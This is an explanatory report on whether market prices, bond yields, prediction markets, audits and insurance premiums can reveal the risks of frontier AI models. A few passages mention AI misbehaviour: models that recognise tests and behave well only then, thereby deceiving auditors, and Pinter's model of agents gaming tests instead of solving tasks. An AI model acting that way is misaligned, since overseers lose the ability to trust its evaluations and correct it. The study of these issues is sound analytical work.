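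Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of experiments on whether trading combines the information that different traders hold. The theory of rational expectations, under which traders infer as much as they can from prices, predicted the same result in all three, but trading combined the information efficiently in only two. In one of these, all the traders had the same preferences. In the other, they could trade a separate security for each possible outcome, which paid only if that outcome occurred.

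Ordinary shares in a frontier developer probably meet neither condition. Investors differ in their tolerance for risk and in how long they can wait. A share's price also depends on a model's sales, its competitors and everything else that affects the company, so no trader can use the share to bet on the model's dangers alone.

Other researchers have also found that market design matters. Forsythe and Lundholm (1990), in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market*, gave rational expectations the best chance of success. They found evidence for them, then investigated which features of the market they depended on. Most such experiments have put all the traders in a single market. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, point out that it was not known whether information also spreads when people who know different things trade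 in separate markets, which is roughly the position of a developer's insurers and shareholders.

Traders in these markets received their information for free. Sunder (1992), in *Market for Information*, charged for it, which tests Grossman and Stiglitz's theory more directly. In one version, he sold information about an asset's uncertain payout to a fixed number of the highest bidders. The asset's price came close to revealing everything the buyers had learned, so traders gained little by buying the information, and its price fell almost to zero. In another version, he fixed the price of information at a fairly high level. The number of buyers then adjusted, and so did the amount that the asset's price revealed, until the buyers could roughly recover what they had paid.

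Grossman and Stiglitz's theory predicts this pattern, and both versions of the experiment are somewhat relevant to safety evaluations. An investor who commissions a study pays a fixed cost however many others do the same, as in the fixed-price version. An evaluator who has already finished a study and wants to sell copies is closer to Sunder's auction. If the share price quickly reveals the findings, the evaluator may struggle to recover the cost of even a modest study, let alone a $1.9 million laboratory trial.

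However, a laboratory asset pays out soon after trading ends, so Sunder's traders did not face the long wait that can deter investors from studying catastrophic risks. His results are good evidence that people respond to the cost of information roughly as the theory predicts, but much weaker evidence that anyone would pay to investigate a rare and distant harm.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

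Outsiders who cannot afford their own investigation may rely on an auditor, but the company usually chooses and pays that auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits since 1996.

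The existing system barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors apparently often reported measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and about half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

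- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

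Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. In that sample, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower under the new system, a reduction of about 80 percent.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues measured this in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, so the result does not depend on the auditors' honesty. They think plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit.

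The experiment gives strong evidence that the package as a whole worked. It also suggests that the old system, rather than a few bad auditors, was to blame, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules.

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of only about 30 plants each. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that linking auditors' pay to accuracy further improved reporting in the second year.

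They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee, accept a bribe from the plant and go on inventing readings. Without random assignment, an auditor could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, so a government that introduced only central payment could not count on an 80 percent fall in false reports.

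Some evidence from finance suggests that ratings depend on who pays for them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

### Few developers, expert readers and rare harms

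Frontier developers are likely to withhold bad results, much as the senders in Jin and colleagues' game did. They have lawyers and communications staff to predict how outsiders will react, so they should be at least as good as the senders at judging when withholding a result will help them.

Outsiders may be more suspicious than the receivers were, because many readers of safety reports are professionals and a single analyst who notices that a test is missing can tell everyone else. But even experts may have as much trouble correcting their mistakes as the receivers did, because they see only a few frontier AI developers and may never learn what a missing evaluation found.

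Learning from experience is even harder when harms are rare. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, lemons were wrong 85 percent of the time, yet over 30 rounds participants learned little about how common lemons were. If a model fails dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 uses, a customer has a 97 percent chance of seeing no failure in 30 uses. The lemons also cost participants their own money, whereas a dangerous model may mainly harm people other than its customers.

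The conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied probably carries over to frontier AI, and it may be worse there. A team of auditors in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so it could lose one client without losing much of its income. An evaluator with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Randomly assigning evaluators would also be less useful if only two or three organisations could do the work.

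Random checks would also have to be more frequent. An auditor who lies about 15 plants, each with a 20 percent chance of a backcheck, has about a 4 percent chance of avoiding them all. At the same rate, an evaluator who lies about three models has a 51 percent chance. A regulator could check every evaluation, which might be affordable because there are so few developers.

Deciding what a check should measure is harder. Two honest teams using the same equipment on the same chimney can expect similar readings, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a second team, they might prefer conventional methods to ones that could find something new. Backchecks could catch an evaluator who lied about a test result, but would be much less likely to catch one who chose an easy test.

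Surprise visits were useful in Gujarat because plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls just for the audit. Unannounced checks would not solve the problem of models that recognise tests, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises one could deceive both the auditor and the team that checks the auditor's work.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator with clear legal limits and the power to punish plants that exceeded them. Better audits might not make frontier models safer if nobody has decided what result is unacceptable. The experiment is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can give a regulator more honest reports. But the auditors in Gujarat sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, so the experiment did not test how much of that information would reach investors, insurers or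 the public.

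## Market data: what share prices, bond yields and forecasts show

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to society is $100 billion. Because of limited liability, the shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion, or 1 percent of the firm's value. If the chance of disaster doubles to 2 percent, society's expected loss rises by $100 billion, but the shares should fall only about 1 percent. Shares in large technology companies often move that much in a day for no obvious reason, so an outsider would probably not notice. These figures are illustrative, although Anthropic's market value in early December 2026 was close to $1.5 trillion.

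The share price could fall by more if the disaster would also hurt investors' other holdings, because a dollar is worth more to people who have just lost money elsewhere. If investors value a dollar in a disaster at three times its ordinary value, doubling the risk should lower the share price by about 3 percent.

Extinction is a special case because no asset pays its holder afterwards. A risk of extinction should lower the value of every long-lived asset, so a supermarket chain's shares would fall as much as those of the developer that created the risk. A trader who privately learned that one developer's model might kill everyone could not profit by selling that developer's shares and buying the supermarket's, unless he expected the news to come out and a regulator to act on it before the disaster.

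### Share returns and news about AI risk

If investors dislike a risk that affects many firms at once, they should pay less for the shares most exposed to it, and those shares should then earn higher average returns. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) looked for these higher returns. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, used software to group them into recurring themes, and matched the themes to the seven kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. This gave a daily news score for four of the seven kinds. For each US share, Shen measured how closely recent returns had followed surprises in each score, then checked whether the more sensitive shares earned more the following month.

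Only misinformation risk had a reliable premium. An investor who bought the fifth of shares most sensitive to it and sold the least sensitive fifth would have earned about 0.5 percent a month, or 6 to 7 percent a year, after adjusting for the usual influences on returns. A premium for misinformation also appeared in all 30 versions of a second set of tests. None of the 90 estimates for the other three kinds of risk (privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm) was statistically significant.

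However, the "misinformation" score comes from a single theme about elections, regulation and online platforms, and has little to do with false information. It peaks at events such as the passage of the EU AI Act and US executive orders, and Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. The premium also appears in data from before ChatGPT, so it can hardly reflect investors' judgement of today's frontier models.

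There is also reason to doubt the premium itself, because without the adjustments the difference in returns could easily be chance. In addition, the gap in sensitivity to the news between the top and bottom fifths of shares was about 95 percent smaller in the month after Shen sorted them, which suggests the sorting mostly picked up noise.

Shen could not test the kind of risk closest to safety evaluations, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", because it produced no news score. She had predicted that it probably would not carry a premium, because most failures so far had affected particular systems, and investors can protect themselves from those by holding many different shares. A premium would have shown only how much investors dislike this kind of risk in general, not which developer's model was dangerous.

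### Growth and extinction in one interest rate

Bond yields may be more useful for judging the largest risks. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to transform the world for better or worse. People save less if they expect to be much richer or don't expect to live to spend their savings, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

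A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, makes the argument more exact. Leaving out uncertainty about growth, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *γg*.

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *g* is 1 percent, *γ* is 2 and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 percent. It rises to 4 percent if expected growth increases to 1.5 percent or if people come to expect a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, so an outsider who saw only the rate could not tell which had happened.

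Chow and colleagues have good evidence for the part about growth. They find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. They consider share prices a worse guide because faster growth would raise both companies' profits and the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so even good news about AI could lower share prices.

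When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, in a forum post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

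Interest rates could also rise because people compete for wealth before AI arrives, a reason unrelated to growth or extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over people's jobs and that the income from that work will go to whoever controls the AI, in proportion to their wealth when it arrives. In his model, this competition pushes up interest rates well in advance.

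### Bond yields when developers release models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields change when developers release new models. A yield is the yearly return that a buyer earns by holding a bond until it matures. The paper's updated version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect either rapid growth or extinction.

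To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they put the probability of getting such a result by chance at about 4 percent when they looked 15 trading days either side of each release, and 13 percent when they looked 30 days either side. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time instead, gave 8 and 15 percent respectively, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming.

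Andrews and Farboodi split AI model releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved earlier or later around the release date. Bond yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, which seemed to bring good news about AI progress, but not around the other 13. The S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia mostly showed no unusual movement around either group.

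If the Ramsey rule is right and *γ* is 2, each release on average lowered the yearly growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or a world so rich that nobody needs savings) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in that estimate adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9 percent, which is almost 60 percent over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond traders ever thought an extreme outcome was that likely. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

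Comparing two kinds of government bond can test whether extinction risk alone explains the price changes around the releases. Suppose an ordinary bond costs $60 and an inflation-linked bond that matures on the same day costs $80. A new 10 percent chance of extinction before that day would cut the prices to $54 and $72, so the first bond would still cost three-quarters as much as the second. In the data, the ratio between the two prices did change around the releases, at least for bonds with nine or more years to run, so a change in the chance of extinction, or of paradise, cannot be the whole explanation.

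Other explanations do not require investors to be pessimistic about growth. AI may enrich people who already save a lot, and they may put some of the gains into government bonds. It may also mainly benefit shareholders and leave bondholders expecting to be poorer, as in a later model by Maresca in which AI lowers interest rates. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) also questions the pessimistic reading, suggesting that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, which is some evidence against that explanation.

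The pattern may also depend on which models a researcher counts. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 model releases, including 23 of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the open ones. Across all 47 releases, the change was roughly zero.

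These figures would fit a belief that open models are more dangerous, but they would also fit a belief that open models will produce more growth, or that more firms will borrow money to use them. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, the division that mattered most in Andrews and Farboodi's results. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers whose main models were open. The studies disagree enough that neither can support a firm conclusion about what investors believe.

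All these dates are also poorly suited to learning about safety. Investors learn from a release how capable a model is, what it costs and how its maker compares with competitors, so any news about danger is mixed with other news.

### When fear raises the price

High prices for AI shares could be a sign that investors are worried about AI. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a sudden leap in AI makes the economy 50 percent larger but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25 percent poorer. Shares in AI companies would do well in that event, so people buy them as insurance. Relative to their dividends, AI shares cost about 1.1 times as much as other shares if the yearly chance of the leap is 0.1 percent, and twice as much if it is 1 percent.

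A chance of extinction has the opposite effect, because investors who die can't benefit from insurance. Chen's results include two cases in which AI shares cost about 1.7 times as much as others. In one, the yearly chance of the leap is 0.8 percent and it never causes extinction. In the other, the chance is 1 percent and a fifth of leaps cause extinction. A regulator who saw the ratio of 1.7 could not tell whether the yearly risk of extinction was zero or 0.2 percent.

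AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen admits in the preface that one of its later propositions is wrong as written. The point about insurance is simple and doesn't depend on that proposition, but the numbers are best treated as an example of what could happen rather than an estimate.

Markets might also restrain AI systems directly, through wages and the prices of goods. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it for a task their owners did not want, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. As the agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work because they care partly about profit.

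This discipline weakens if the agents' behaviour also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm. Suppose the disaster would destroy half of all profits. Firms expect to keep 95 percent of their profits if its probability is 10 percent, but only 70 percent if it is 60 percent. The agents' reward for passing tests is the same in both cases, so useful work becomes less attractive as the disaster becomes more likely. The same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of misbehaviour, depending on what the agents expect. Knowing everything about each model separately would then not be enough to determine how large the risk was.

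Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible inputs for the model, and their main answers implied a single outcome with little misbehaviour. This should offer little reassurance, because the inputs are AI models' guesses about how AI models behave rather than measurements.

Pinter's model also gives a reason not to read heavy investment as a sign of safety. One investor's decision barely changes the shared risk, so each investor takes that risk as given, and investors can put in too much money even when they understand the danger. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that such firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The spending is therefore good evidence that the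 firms expect AI to be profitable, but weak evidence about harm to anyone else.

### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 gave outsiders a share price that depends mostly on one frontier developer. The company sold its shares at $83. The first trade on Nasdaq was at $111.50, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. The price reached $115.10 that day and closed at $97.17, then fell to $73.85 on November 25 and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). The price rose 44 percent in those last five days.

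Individual share price moves need not reflect news about safety. Anthropic's shares fell 8.77 percent to $88.65 on the second day (webindia123, *Anthropic shares fall nearly 9% to USD 88.65*, 2026), but *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) described a wider sell-off in AI shares at the time. SpaceX listed in June at $135, rose as high as $225.64 by its third day of trading and was back at $137.92 by the end of November. Large swings may be normal for very large new listings.

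Anthropic's offering put only about 8 percent of the company's shares on the market. It raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, so it sold about 1.1 billion shares. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* valued the company at $1.63 trillion with the price around $121, which implies about 13.5 billion shares in total. (The $2 trillion valuation that news reports gave at the debut must be based on more shares, perhaps including employees' unused options.) Even if the whole $119.5 billion in Dina's headline came from selling shares at $83, the portion sold would be about 11 percent.

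With so few shares in circulation, pessimists have more trouble influencing the price. To bet against a company, a trader normally borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If few shares are available to borrow, this becomes expensive or impossible, and the price mostly reflects optimists' views. Founders, employees and early investors in a new listing usually accept a lock-up, a promise not to sell for some months. When it ends, the price may fall because many of them want to sell at once, even if they know nothing bad about the company.

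Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, connected the weak first week to what the prospectus said about governance and the supply of shares. Governance matters because, where founders keep control, an outside investor who discovers a safety problem cannot vote to fix it. The investor can profit from the research only by trading, which makes the research less worthwhile.

Markets came closest to reacting to safety news on December 3. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released four papers describing theoretical attacks on two widely used encryption methods. Anthropic and seven other companies then urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption. On December 3, Anthropic's shares rose 8.3 percent to close at $121.04. CoinGape reported that the cybersecurity companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike each rose about 13 percent, while Bitcoin, which relies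 on encryption, fell about 11 percent.

If traders were responding to the papers, they treated a potentially dangerous capability as good news for the company that had it. Any worry about harm showed up in the price of Bitcoin, whose owners it might harm. This suggests regulators might learn more by watching assets that an AI model could damage than by watching its developer's shares. But the papers came out on a Monday, and the largest price moves came that Thursday. US agencies also saw no immediate, widespread threat to existing encryption.

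Investors had other reasons to buy Anthropic shares that week. Analysts at the investment bank Baird had set a target price of $125, and traders expected the company to join the Nasdaq 100, a share index that many funds copy. After trading closed on December 3, Nasdaq confirmed that Anthropic would join on December 21. JPMorgan estimated that index funds would have to buy more than $12 billion of its shares, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. These purchases are noise trading in the strict sense, because the funds have to buy the shares regardless of their view of the company.

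The price rose overnight to $125.25, then fell about 8 percent to $115.11 after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was almost 20 percent short of its revenue target. That fall was about eight times as large as the one a doubling of catastrophic risk would cause in the example with the $1.5 trillion firm.

### What an event study would need

Economists measure reactions to news with event studies, which compare a share's return around an event with the return it would normally have had. Researchers first use past data to estimate how the share moves with the rest of the market. If Anthropic's shares usually rise 1.5 percent when technology shares rise 1 percent, and they rise 4 percent on a day when technology shares rise 2 percent, the news can explain at most 1 percentage point of the rise. Researchers commonly use a hundred or more trading days of data for this estimate, but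 Anthropic had only ten at the close on December 3.

A single event is rarely enough to detect an effect on a share price. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move 4 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. A researcher would need about 125 comparable events to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 1 percent. If the typical daily move fell to 2 percent, about 31 events would be enough. An event study could detect a single piece of news that moved the price by 10 or 15 percent, but a modest change in the chance of a disaster would take years to detect.

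The researcher also has to know when investors learned the news. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but Nvidia's record loss of $589 billion in market value, which press reports attributed to the model, came a week later. A study of the first two days after the release would have missed that loss. A longer window captures slow reactions but also more unrelated news. A developer may also have chosen when to announce an incident, perhaps picking a day when other news would hide it.

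Only the unexpected part of the news should move a share price. Investors in Anthropic had already read a long list of possible disasters in its prospectus, so they might learn nothing new from a minor incident. Researchers should also sort the events before looking at prices, separating news about what a model can do from news about whether its safeguards work. If half of the events raise the price by 3 percent and half lower it by 3 percent, the average change is zero, which would wrongly suggest that investors do not care.

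Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have many years of price data, but both earn most of their money from advertising. If a tenth of a company's value depends on its AI models and a safety problem destroys a fifth of that, its shares would fall by only 2 percent. Meta's shares fell about 2 percent on December 3, but so did Microsoft's and Amazon's, so the fall can't be attributed to news about Meta's AI models.

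### Bets and forecasts about catastrophe

A prediction market seems to avoid these difficulties because traders can bet on one event instead of a whole company. A contract might pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents suggests a probability of about 10 percent.

Bets cannot measure the risk of human extinction. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the contract is worthless however likely extinction is. A contract that pays $1 in 2040 if humans still exist does not help either, because anyone alive to collect would also be paid by a safe $1 bond due that year. The two should cost the same whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

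People could collect on a smaller catastrophe, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that causes $1 trillion of damage, but they might have to wait a long time. Suppose everyone agrees that the attack has a 1 percent chance of happening within ten years, and a contract pays $1 at the end of that time if it does. Safe bonds earn 4 percent a year, and the market pays no interest on the money traders put up. Betting on the attack then earns more than a bond, on average, only if the contract costs less than about 0.7 cents, and betting against it does so only if the contract costs more than about 33 cents. Between those prices, nobody has a financial reason to correct the market. Some markets pay interest on traders' money, which narrows the range considerably.

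Thin trading makes this worse. If traders have staked only $100,000 on a question, nobody will pay for a $1.9 million laboratory trial to win it, so the price can reflect little beyond what people already knew for free. Some questions are also worded in ways that make them hard to settle. Judges can agree on whether a company released a model by a certain date, but may never agree on whether AI caused a particular war, or on the day humans lost control.

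Forecasting websites such as Metaculus do not require anyone to tie up money, but some questions still attract far more participants than others. Andrews and Farboodi report that by June 2026 more than 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive. Only 344 had forecast how long it would take to get from weak general AI to superintelligence, and 144 when the world economy would first grow by more than 30 percent in a year. A forecast can also stop being informative. By autumn 2023 the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 was consistently above 95 percent, so later good news could hardly raise it.

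Forecasting websites score their forecasters, which creates the same problem with extinction as betting does. A common scoring method penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If humanity survives, someone who honestly gave extinction a 10 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.01, while someone who said zero gets none. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to penalise the forecaster who said zero. A forecaster who cares only about his score should therefore always say zero.

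Some methods can score forecasts without a known outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed, forecasters try to predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If both groups think the best way to do this is to work out the true answer, the method encourages careful research, and it can produce an answer within weeks instead of decades. But it rewards agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not penalize a mistake that both groups share.

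The method is especially bad at revealing private results. Suppose a forecaster has seen a confidential evaluation that puts the risk at 30 percent, and she expects the other group, which has not seen it, to say 5 percent. She will get the best score by saying 5 percent too. In an ordinary prediction market she could profit from what she knew, if the law allowed it and the question could be settled.

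Prediction markets do better with short, clear questions. Björkegren mentions a Polymarket market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. Its price began to rise four days before the release. A similar market could ask whether METR's next estimate for a model will exceed some number of hours, or whether a developer will report a serious incident before the end of the year. Traders might reveal part of a private result early, but only if someone was going to publish enough of it to settle the bet.

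## Insurance records: what premiums and exclusions show

An insurer can ask a frontier developer for its evaluation results before quoting a price, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do. The developer has a reason to answer because it wants the policy, and to answer honestly because a false statement on an application may allow the insurer to refuse a claim later. Insurers could therefore learn results that never reach traders. The public might then learn something from the premium, or from an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy.

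### How an insurer sets a price

Insurers use application forms to ask customers about past losses, precautions and how they run their business. An insurer may also send an engineer to inspect a factory's sprinklers, and it can run tests on an AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely the model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit of the technology.

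Insurers also learn from claims, but this works much better for cars than for frontier models. A motor insurer with 100,000 customers can soon tell whether their yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent or 4 percent, because it will receive about 1,000 or 4,000 claims a year. An insurer that covered five frontier developers for ten years would have a 61 percent chance of receiving no claims if each developer's yearly risk were 1 percent, and a 13 percent chance if it were 4 percent. If it had initially thought the two equally likely, ten years without a claim would leave it only 82 percent sure that the lower figure was right. By then the developers would have replaced their models many times, and a newly released model has no claims history. Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon said in April 2026 that cyber insurance pricing rests on historical claims data, according to Insurance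 Times.

The insurer then turns what it knows into a premium. Part of the premium covers the expected loss, which is the average amount the insurer expects to pay out. The rest is the premium load, which covers expenses, the cost of keeping capital ready for claims, and a margin for uncertainty. Imagine a developer that pays $2.5 million a year for $50 million of cover, where any claim would use up the full $50 million. An outsider who knew only the premium and the limit could not tell which row of this table was right:

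| Yearly chance of a full loss | Expected loss | Premium load | Premium divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $2 million | 5 |
| 2% | $1 million | $1.5 million | 2.5 |
| 4% | $2 million | $0.5 million | 1.25 |

The outsider could at least conclude that the insurer put the chance of a disaster below 5 percent a year, since otherwise it would expect to lose money. This information is limited, because 5 percent a year is a very high upper limit for a disaster.

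Comparing developers' premiums can help show which one an insurer considers riskier. If an insurer charges one developer $2.5 million and another $5 million for identical policies, and it multiplies expected losses by the same factor for both, it must expect twice the losses from the second. But insurers usually charge more when they know less, so the second developer might be just as safe as the first and have refused to share its test results.

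### Harm above the policy limit

As in the earlier example of a $1 billion policy, the premium also doesn't reflect how far the damage might exceed the policy limit. Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance and the limit is $50 million. The insurer's expected loss is $500,000 whether the accident would do $60 million of damage or $600 billion, but the total expected harm is $600,000 in the first case and $6 billion in the second. The insurer has no financial reason to find out which case applies, so its files may not contain that information either.

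Outsiders can rarely see what a company like OpenAI pays for insurance. Insurers in the United States submit many of their policy forms and rates to state regulators through a system called SERFF. Researchers can download these filings, and the consulting firm Milliman has used AI to analyse those from California, New York and Texas. The filings sometimes show how an insurer calculates a plumber's premium, but they mostly concern standard products. A large company usually negotiates its own policies, often with insurers that do not have to file their forms and rates, and both sides keep the price private.

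### Evidence from older kinds of insurance

Premiums can contain information that investors lack. Martin Boyer and Léa Stern studied directors' and officers' insurance at Canadian companies that were listing their shares for the first time. This insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders. Insurers charged more per dollar of cover to companies whose shares later performed worse in their first year. Companies that paid higher rates also had more volatile shares. This is encouraging because the insurers set their prices before the poor performance and apparently knew something that the market did not.

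Canadian companies had disclosed what they paid for directors' and officers' insurance, which US companies generally don't disclose. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the rising cost of its cover, but investors would learn more from the amount and from what other developers pay. A rise alone is hard to interpret because any company about to go public becomes a bigger target for lawsuits. Boyer and Stern's result also concerns poor share performance, which is common enough that insurers have plenty of experience with it.

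Cyber insurance is a closer comparison to AI, but the evidence that its premiums reflect risk is weaker. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read more than 200 cyber insurance filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California for a study published in 2019. Some insurers charged a flat rate. Others based the price on the customer's revenue or assets and adjusted it for industry, but only some of them also adjusted it for the customer's security. Several insurers admitted that they had little data on losses, and some had borrowed prices from competitors or from other kinds of insurance. An outsider can learn little about a customer's security from a premium that depends mainly on revenue.

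Cyber premiums have also tended to change after losses rather than in anticipation of them. The broker Marsh reported that US cyber insurance prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130 percent higher than a year earlier, following a wave of ransomware attacks that was already public knowledge.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring rare disasters. US law requires the operator of a large reactor to buy about $500 million of liability cover, which a pool of insurers provides. The US nuclear regulator has put the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.3 million a year, or 0.26 percent of the amount covered. The insurers must therefore think the chance of a full payout in any given year is below 0.26 percent. Their largest loss so far was about $71 million, from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

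If damage from a US reactor accident exceeds the $500 million covered by the first layer of insurance, all the country's reactor operators must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. They pay nothing for this second layer until an accident happens, so it has no price for outsiders to observe. Neither layer reveals much about the worst accidents. Because premiums pay for only the first $500 million of coverage, they would be the same whether the worst possible accident cost $20 billion or well over $100 billion, as the Japanese government estimates the Fukushima disaster did.

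Catastrophe bonds give outsiders the most information. An insurer that wants protection against a Florida hurricane, for example, sells a bond to investors and pays them a spread, which is interest above the safe rate. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, the investors lose some or all of their money and the insurer keeps it. The offering documents include a modelling firm's estimate of the expected loss, so investors can split the spread into the expected loss and the load, which is the remainder. If the modelled loss is 3 percent a year and the spread is 9 percent, the load is 6 percentage points.

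Spreads have typically been about two to four times the modelled loss, and the multiple has tended to rise after expensive disasters, when investors have less money or are less willing to take risks. A spread can therefore double even when the chance of a hurricane has not changed. Outsiders can notice this only because they can compare the spread with the modelled loss, which depends on more than a century of storm records. Nobody has similar records for frontier AI.

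### What AI developers can buy

AI developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance to cover the harms that worry regulators. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an incentive to estimate high, but even $10 billion would be 200 times Munich Re's limit.

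Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 30 times the Munich Re limit. The company paid $300 million of it in 2025 and still listed $1.2 billion as a liability in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*.

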